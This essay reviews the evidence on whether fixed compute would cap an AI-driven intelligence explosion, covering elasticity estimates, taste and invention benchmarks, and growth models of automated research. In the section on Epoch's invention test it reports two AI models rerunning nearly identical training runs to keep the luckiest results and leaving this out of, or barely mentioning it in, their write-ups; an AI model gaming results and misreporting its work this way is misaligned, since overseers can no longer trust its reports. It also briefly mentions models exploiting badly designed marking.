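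Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, and he calls these numbers very tentative. By an explosion he means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. At the current rate, which Ho and Whitfill put at roughly a tripling of efficiency each year, that increase would take more than ten years. Research would therefore have to run more than ten times faster on average, even if ideas got no harder to find. This is impossible if the speed-up is capped at 5.7. At $\rho = -0.2$, with equal weights, it would take on average over a thousand times today's research labour. Davidson expects the choice of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 to make little difference early on, but with a thousand times the labour, the formula already gives a speed-up of about 10 at $\rho = -0.2$ and 32 at $\rho = 0$.

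### Evidence from the growth of AI

A reader made a different argument in the comments on a forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Since 2012, when a network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on leading AI systems has grown by only three or four. The reader argued that if labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless as the ratio between them changed.

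Suppose that labour and compute were in balance in 2012 and that compute has since grown 10,000 times more than labour. At $\rho = -0.4$, the formula gives a research speed-up of only about 0.02% from 1% more compute today. Yet AI researchers keep asking for more compute. If labour and compute instead came into balance only recently, extra researchers would have been almost useless in 2012, which is also hard to believe. The commenter added that companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share is plainly growing.

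Another commenter replied that a change in the mix of compute and labour doesn't show much by itself. Compute has become far cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have shifted towards it unless the two were perfect complements. Estimating σ requires comparing the size of the shift with the size of the price change.

Davidson found the original objection compelling against the simple version of the formula. He thought it much weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments that use perhaps 1% as much compute as the largest training run. That number equals

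$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{total compute}}{\text{compute of the largest training run}}$$

Total compute has grown enormously, but the largest training runs have too, so $E$ may have stayed level or fallen. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown about tenfold over a decade, after allowing for duplicated effort and lower average quality. At $\rho = -0.4$, a tenfold shift would make experiments scarcer relative to labour, but 1% more labour would still speed up research by 0.28%. This version also explains the spending, since a company has to keep buying compute just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

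So a low ceiling is compatible with the history that seems to refute it, if experiments have to grow along with the models. Davidson doubts that they do. He believes that developers have scaled their largest runs faster than their total compute, and he argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade if near-frontier experiments were essential. A commenter questioned the premise, arguing that a company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale. Davidson said he wasn't confident about the trend.

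The first commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Its progress would surely be much slower, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if raising researchers to the level of OpenAI's present staff sped up progress tenfold, but improving them further hardly helped. Davidson replied on the sceptic's behalf that the coincidence may be real, because the aliens couldn't use all the chips they already had, whereas real researchers are short of compute. But he didn't fully believe this, because the aliens could use their spare compute to run everything at a larger scale. He considers the alien comparison probably the best argument against a low ceiling, even in the near-frontier version.

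### What happens when experiments get cheaper too

The production function describes research at a single moment, but whether progress explodes depends on how today's discoveries affect later research. For that reason, some people in this debate would drop the function and return to the growth model, with compute held constant and experiments added as a second input that better software makes cheaper:

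$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{1-\beta}\,(A^{e}K)^{\kappa}\,(A L)^{\lambda}$$

The exponents $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ describe how strongly research depends on experiments and on labour. The new quantity, $e$, describes how much greater software efficiency increases the number of useful experiments the same chips can run. Doubling efficiency doubles that number if $e = 1$ and leaves it unchanged if $e = 0$. With $K$ and $L$ constant, the growth rate rises if $e\kappa + \lambda > \beta$.

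No ceiling appears in this model, but that isn't because anyone has shown there is none. Multiplying the two inputs together amounts to assuming that σ is 1. It seems better to put the constant-elasticity function inside the growth model. Then, if $e = 1$, each doubling of efficiency doubles both inputs, so it doubles the total research input whatever σ may be, and $r > 1$ is enough for an explosion. If $e$ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, experiments eventually hold everything else back. The research input then grows only as fast as $A^{e}$, and the condition becomes

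$$e \times r > 1$$

At $r = 1.2$, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, $e$ has to be above 0.83. If $r$ were 3, $e$ would only have to be above a third. So an explosion is possible even if research labour and compute are strong complements, as long as better software sufficiently reduces the compute needed for useful experiments.

The value of $e$ depends on how large an experiment has to be. It is close to 1 if small trial runs predict what works in large ones, and close to 0 if only near-frontier runs are informative. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research by a University of Chicago team that points towards the lower end, because the improvements that help most at scale also took the most compute to find and check. A developer has some control over $e$. It could stop increasing the capability of its models for a while, train each new one with less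 compute and use the compute saved for experiments. This would delay the use of its better algorithms in a more capable model.

### Measurements from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume that each company chooses whatever mix of staff and research compute does the job most cheaply. If $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ their wage and $p$ the price of compute, this implies

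$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

If compute gets 10% cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using about 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. If it uses only 2% more, σ is about 0.2.

Estimated this way, σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundred times the labour would make research 35 times faster. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, treating the second input as frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, which meant controlling for the size of each company's training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

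An invented company shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose that the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. The company doubles its staff and buys twelve times as much compute, so each employee now has six times as much. A sixfold response to a twofold price change gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 2} \approx 2.6$$

But suppose that the company's largest training run has also grown sixfold, and that an experiment is worth running only at 1% of that size. Each experiment now takes six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. With twelve times the compute, the company can run twice as many experiments, but it also has twice as many staff. The number of experiments per employee hasn't changed despite the higher cost of each experiment, so σ is zero.

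The two estimates therefore differ because they rest on different assumptions about experiments, and data on prices and staff can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to favour the frontier-scale version. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it did. They also note that they have better data for the raw-compute version.

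None of the data is very good. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements for some years and pieced them together from job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest. They inferred the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

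Research compute is the least reliable number. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. If the true ratio never changed, the constant in the equation would absorb any error in the assumed ratio, but if it did change, both estimates could be wrong.

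The frontier-scale estimate is especially vulnerable to error because it assumes a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. That ratio is the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, so the estimate assumes that every company could run the same number every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It is hard to learn how companies trade experiments against staff when the number of experiments in the data never changes.

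The raw-compute estimate has a different problem. It attributes all the growth in companies' compute purchases to falling prices, although companies also bought more because larger models turned out to work better and investors were willing to pay for them. This probably makes labour and compute look like better substitutes than they are. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences by using local wage levels, which a single AI company can barely affect, and got similar results. But local wages can't separate the effect of cheaper chips from the effect of an AI boom.

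They also reran the analysis using only data from 2020 onwards, which gave 1.49 for the raw-compute version and −0.77 for the frontier-scale one. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave 2.30 and −0.01. When they adjusted the price of compute, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other raw-compute estimates are above it. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 300, which fits Davidson's view well. Its 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.1, so it is also compatible with Epoch's factory figure and with no ceiling at all.

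Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. They add that it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger, the assumption that separates the two estimates. A month later, Tadepalli acknowledged that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour and left the question to future research.

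### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. This would remove the biggest problem with the company data, because chance would set the budgets instead of prices or investors' enthusiasm. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the amount of research labour, so that some teams get more people, some get more compute and some get both. They expect this to be expensive and suggest two cheaper options. A developer could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

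The question about doubling both researchers and compute helps identify what limits progress. Suppose a manager says that doubling the researchers alone would speed progress up by only 20%. The cause could be a shortage of compute or researchers duplicating each other's work. If doubling both inputs would speed progress up by only 25%, duplication is the more likely cause. If it would nearly double the pace, a shortage of compute is more likely.

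But a doubling is too small to settle the dispute between Epoch and Davidson. With equal weights and no duplication, doubling the researchers alone would speed research up by 38% at σ = 0.71, 41% at σ = 1 and 47% at σ = 2.58, and no manager could tell these apart. The survey could detect a σ close to zero, which would be worth knowing, because doubling the researchers would then achieve almost nothing. Distinguishing the other values requires multiplying research labour by ten or a hundred. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can give a team a hundred times as much AI labour, so Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper trial may also be more informative.

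These trials measure σ, but a developer would also want to know $e$. Ho and Whitfill's proposed test comes closest to measuring $e$. It checks whether small-scale discoveries carry over to large training runs. Developers that can't afford experiments at the largest scale could test algorithms at several smaller sizes and count how many stop helping at each increase in size. If most still help after a hundredfold increase in compute, near-frontier experiments are probably less important than the sceptics think.

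Ho and Whitfill also suggest a cheaper approach, which is to look at where advances in software come from. If most come from the companies with the most compute, compute is probably the scarce input. If they keep coming from the same few people, talent may matter more. But the richest companies also hire the most talented people, so the two patterns would be hard to separate without a trial. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled experiments on how much of the progress comes from better training data, because they think an intelligence explosion would be less likely if most of it did.

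The length of a trial also matters, because one lasting a few weeks would probably underestimate σ. A team that suddenly receives a hundred times its usual AI labour will probably waste much of it at first, while it works out how to use so many researchers with so few chips. A short trial would mostly measure this adjustment period.

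## How much can better judgement get out of the same computing power?

When experiments are scarce, a researcher most needs what people in the field call research taste, which is the ability to choose promising problems, design experiments that answer the question, and draw the right conclusions. A researcher with good taste learns more from each hour of computing time.

Better taste enters the production function in a different place from extra labour. Suppose it makes one hour of experimental compute as useful as $\tau$ hours were before. The pace of research becomes

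$$Y = \left[\alpha (\tau K)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Better judgement raises the ceiling on output with unlimited labour from $\alpha^{1/\rho}$ to $\tau\alpha^{1/\rho}$. If $\tau$ is 2.3, the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the factory estimates becomes 13. Better judgement therefore helps even if labour and compute are strong complements, and if $\tau$ could rise without limit, there would be no ceiling.

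### How a better researcher saves compute

Thinking can replace testing only when results follow some pattern. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes the possible designs as a landscape that researchers explore by testing. AI doesn't help at all if every point is an independent random draw, because one test reveals nothing about the next, but it could help a great deal if the landscape has a hidden structure. Suppose a training method has 1,000 possible settings. Finding the best one takes 1,000 tests if their results are random, but at most 15 if the results form a single smooth hill, because comparing two settings shows which way the peak lies.

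A good researcher also chooses more informative experiments. A yes-or-no trial whose outcome is already 95% certain yields 0.29 bits of information on average, while one with even odds yields one bit, about 3.5 times as much. One bit is the most such a trial can yield, so any researcher, however clever, needs about ten trials to find the best of 1,000 equally plausible ideas, and has to repeat some of them because results are noisy. Prior knowledge can shorten the list of plausible ideas, but much of that knowledge came from earlier experiments.

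Stopping failures early can save even more computing power. Say a developer wants to compare 16 training methods. Testing each one to the end takes 16 full training runs. Instead, the developer could give each method a sixteenth of a full run, drop the worse half, double the total training of the rest, and repeat until one is left. That takes two and a half full runs, or three once the winner has finished training. But this procedure drops methods that start slowly, even if one of them would have finished best.

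Testing on small models takes even less compute, but it only helps if the results predict how large models will behave. Finding more efficient algorithms has the widest effect, since it can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and final training runs. However, the savings overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several well-known improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

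Even with perfect judgement about experiments, a lab would still need compute for the final training run. If experiments take 90% of research compute, as one estimate suggests for OpenAI in 2024, eliminating all of them would cut the total to a tenth. Making them all 2.3 times as efficient would cut the total by about half, from 100 units to 49.

### A test of taste against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of $\tau$ so far. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours of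 computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours of calendar time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject, then worked under the same limits without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for the AI models. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

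Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The standard was the best human attempt on each task, so a typical expert would have trailed Opus 5.5 by more. But the tasks had quick feedback and results that were easy to check, which probably favoured the AI models.

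The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration. This trend can differ from the trend in the multiplier because a model that beats the expert gets its multiplier from how soon it matched the expert's final score, regardless of how much further it improved. Jaffe and Sherburn partly correct for this by also comparing models with one another. So the models are getting much faster at reaching a good result, while the best result they can reach is improving more slowly.

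It is also unclear how well a multiplier measured on one chip would apply to a large company. The experiments ran one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A company that runs thousands of experiments at once gets fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next. The compute budget also leaves out the chips the AI researcher uses to think. Finally, 40 hours on an H100 is roughly $10^{20}$ calculations, about a hundredth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for a notable model in 2023, so the test can't show whether the winning ideas would work in a large training run.

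When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the estimated probability that improving taste alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that taste on their tasks reflects taste in leading companies' research. The trend covers less than a year, and the 95% range for its doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months.

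### A test of invention

Epoch AI's test from the same month gave a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long round of learning from text. The method had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, which were worth thousands of dollars and were 75 times the computing budget of a TasteVal attempt.

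On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives over a strong existing method. But Sol's method also slowed training, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

When they stopped making progress, both models also wasted compute by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher learns almost nothing from such repeats, and a colleague then has to spend time, and perhaps more compute, finding out that the improvement isn't real.

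The two tests are compatible because they set different targets. TasteVal measures how quickly a model can match what an expert achieved in 40 hours of computing. Epoch's test checks whether a model can discover something as good as a published invention, which is probably a much higher standard. A model could match the expert quickly without being able to make such a discovery.

Epoch's agents also had to do everything themselves, including the coding. Newer models that apparently remembered the SDPO paper still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5, which matters when taste is doubling every three months, but the newer models' failures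 suggest that age doesn't explain the whole difference.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's Claude models. It is harder to test how well models choose whole projects, because experts often disagree about which is better. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, but human researchers agree with these labels only an estimated 77% of the time. A model's score measures how often it agrees with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

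*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out more generally that most such benchmarks use narrow tasks with easily verified results. The conclusion in its title is based on early evidence from two case studies.

### Running out of easy gains

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach, so a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick. People with ladders can still reach the higher apples, but more slowly and at greater cost.

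In this model, the first agent can be worth as much as a human researcher, but two agents are worth less than two humans. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in early 2026 could improve an algorithm by about as much as a month of professional work would. To get any further, they needed a stronger underlying model or better software around it. Each new generation of AI would then bring a one-time jump in progress.

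In a public contest, people compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. Some have contributed fundamental changes, such as Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's numbers during training, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. METR studied how much further improvement money can buy in this contest, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. An AI agent finds its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress roughly stops after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact stopping point is uncertain.

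The apple-picking model would also explain why TasteVal's two trends differ, if newer AI models find the easy gains much faster but the hardest gains they can find are only slightly harder than before. It doesn't settle whether the easy gains help to build an AI model that can find harder ones. If they do, the loop continues. If they only reduce the compute needed to train the same AI model, even a huge number of agents will soon run out of improvements to find.

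### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small trials are the biggest source of savings, so it matters whether their results hold for large models. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this saving came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

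Experiments with models of several sizes revealed the larger gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives even an early version of the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

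The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about small trials. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used small training runs to work out how developers should divide compute between making a model bigger and giving it more data. Their rule worked well in the range they had tested but gave large models too little data. DeepMind researchers published a better rule in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it saves a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, assuming that developers really had followed the old one. The remaining improvements save another factor of 2.6:

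$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

A small trial can mislead even a careful researcher. In an invented example, method X cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at every size. Method Y cuts it by a factor of 2 in the small trial, but its saving grows with the fourth root of compute. X looks better in the trial, but in a run 10,000 times larger, Y cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20, compared with 3 for X.

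A better researcher would test both methods at several small sizes, notice that Y's advantage is growing, and extend the trend. That takes only a few more small runs, but small errors in the trend become large ones at full scale. If the true exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.25, Y saves a factor of 13, and if it is 0.3, Y saves a factor of 32. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. Most researchers would drop such a method after the first trial.

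Their own result relies on the same kind of extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small changes in the measured trend. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up transformers and very little time learning to scale up LSTMs, which could exaggerate the difference between the two.

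If the result is roughly right, some past software progress came from adding compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, compared with 352-fold for 2023. Much of the increase came from running an existing invention at a larger scale, and this kind of gain stops when the stock of chips stops growing. New inventions could still bring large gains if they work well at the scale the developer already has.

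### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues take this idea to its extreme in an appendix. The usual model says that capability is the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute, $C = A \times T$. They consider the alternative

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $\min(A,T)$ means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion until $A$ reaches $T$, and after that they do nothing.

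| Algorithms ($A$) | Training compute ($T$) | Capability if $C = A \times T$ | Capability if $C = \min(A,T) \times T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, capability can never exceed $T^2$, or 10,000. Automated research might make algorithms ten times better, as in the third row, with no visible effect. But once more chips arrived, the better algorithms could use them, and ten times the compute would raise capability a hundredfold. A shortage of chips could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability.

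The formula also shows how the historical record could mislead. Researchers can't observe $A$ directly, so they usually calculate it as $C/T$. Whenever $A$ is larger than $T$, that calculation gives $T$. If compute quadrupled in a year, the algorithms would appear to have become four times better, even if nobody had discovered anything.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that algorithms have to work this way. Developers expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale, an example of what economists call directed technical change. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would ever have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or an AI improving itself on fixed chips, might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university labs already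 do to some extent.

This reply seems plausible, and fixed compute would make some research easier, because researchers would no longer have to guess how a method performs on models larger than any they can train. Researchers also made some progress at small scale while most of the incentives favoured large-scale work. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach and colleagues' rates as about 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. A tenfold gain takes nearly six years at the lower rate and two and a half at the higher one. Nobody knows how much the lower rate would rise if the best-funded researchers concentrated on small runs, or how soon they would run out of ideas.

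### Better methods or better data?

A model can also improve because it is trained on better data. The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency counts any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so it would count gains from better data as gains from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 post, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He includes both better filtering of pre-training text and the large sums that developers spend on post-training data.

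For the years up to 2023, the first kind of data probably explains only a minority of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but their total of about 3,400 is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000. Even if better data explained that whole gap, it would account for less than a fifth of the progress on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a comparison of training datasets. Most of the older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the team that made the comparison reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. None of this is strong evidence about post-training data, which has become far more important since 2023, so Millidge could be right about recent progress even if he is wrong about the earlier years.

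The two kinds of data have different limits. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it, for example by designing practice tasks and the programs that mark the answers. Good judgement would matter a lot in this work, because a badly designed task teaches a model to exploit the marking. But AI systems need inference compute to write the tasks, and a developer still has to train a model on them to see whether they help.

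## How much research can AI do when the AI researchers need chips too?

An automated researcher is a trained model running on inference compute. Copying the model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to do research. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore run only a limited number of copies at once, unless each piece of research takes less computing.

The limit may still be very high. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It divided the tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's models could generate in a day by the number that would match one person's working day. Epoch put the daily output at about 19 trillion tokens, based on OpenAI's chips and how many messages ChatGPT sends. The number of tokens in a person's working day is much less certain. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight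 hours, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the same method to AI research. They estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

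Epoch's workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning at greater length. If an expert-level researcher needed a hundred times as much compute as a present model, the estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. OpenAI also needs the chips in Epoch's estimate to serve its customers.

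Actual use inside the company is far lower. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges outside developers, and its 90th-percentile user now uses more than $7,000. Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI, citing the same report, writes that coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's, so this doesn't mean AI does three times as much research as people.

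On a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce grows only if models need less compute to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that, once AI does all the research, even today's efficiency gains would make the workforce 100 times larger within months or years. They cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. But part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Developers also reduce the compute needed to run models by using more compute to train them, and when chips are scarce, that training takes compute from other uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by using only open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, the workforce would take a little over four years to grow 100-fold, unless the pace picks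 up.

### More workers or more skills

A bigger AI workforce is useful only for work that AI can do. Tadepalli's growth model, published in October 2026, therefore separates efficiency (output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). If a new AI model writes the same experimental code with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. If it can fix a failing training run that previously only a person could fix, capability has risen.

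In Tadepalli's model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips carry out a large set of research tasks. People can do all the tasks and AI can do some. The tasks are complements, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. In the estimates from AI companies, σ instead measured how easily staff and compute for experiments can replace each other.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let $X$ be the amount of AI labour, measured in human workforces. Relative to what people would achieve alone, the pace of research is

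$$Y = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

This holds as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human one. Beyond that point people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and $Y$ is simply $1 + X$. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which gives these speeds:

| AI labour, in human workforces | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
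|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Take the case where AI can do 90% of the tasks. People concentrate on the other tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all (σ = 0), research could go at most ten times faster. At σ = 0.61, abundant AI work makes up for some of the shortage of human work, and the ceiling is

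$$\left(\frac{1}{1-0.9}\right)^{1/(1-0.61)} = 10^{2.56} \approx 366$$

More efficient models bring research closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. The tasks that still need people limit everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect. When AI can do only half the tasks, going from ten AI workforces to a thousand raises the speed from 4.3 to just 5.8.

The top row shows the opposite problem, a shortage of AI labour. If AI labour is worth ten human workforces, the total is eleven, so research can go at most 11 times as fast as it would with people alone, however many tasks AI learns. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. If each of OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent running time were worth a day of a researcher's work, the limit there would be 4.1 times.

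Runaway progress on fixed chips therefore requires both efficiency and capability to keep improving faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli defines the efficiency return as how many times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, and the capability return as how many times the ceiling doubles for the same increase. Both returns must exceed 1, and the smaller one eventually determines the rate of progress.

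In this model, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Eth and Davidson assumed complete automation, but Tadepalli shows that an explosion doesn't require it if the human share shrinks fast enough. At σ = 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling 5.9-fold, so moving people to the remaining tasks does a lot to raise capability.

### Turning task lengths into a share of research

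Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of task length, which cover mostly software tasks. The length of task that a model completes half the time is its time horizon, $h$. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human share is then the share of working hours that go into longer tasks, which Tadepalli assumes falls as a power of the horizon:

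$$1-\alpha \propto h^{-k}$$

With $k = 1.31$, each doubling of the horizon leaves people with $2^{-1.31}$, or 40%, of the work they had before. If they were doing half of all research, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

METR's figures show the time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, but part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips wouldn't allow. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the total growth to better software, which implies that the horizon would double about every 285 days if the stock of chips were fixed.

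| Input | Baseline | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Four estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Growth of research labour, per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth of time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | METR's tests since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Growth of algorithms against growth of training compute |
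| $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Tasks that people completed while METR timed them |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | An economic model of AI automation |

The growth figures are again continuous rates, and the returns follow directly:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07 \qquad r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

Tadepalli gives the capability return as 3.45, and the difference is rounding. Both 95% ranges extend well below 1.

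The efficiency figure of 0.92 is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, because it measures the cost of running models, which determines the size of an AI workforce. Three estimates based on training share the other half equally: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for the gains that didn't depend on scale in the experiments comparing transformers with older designs.

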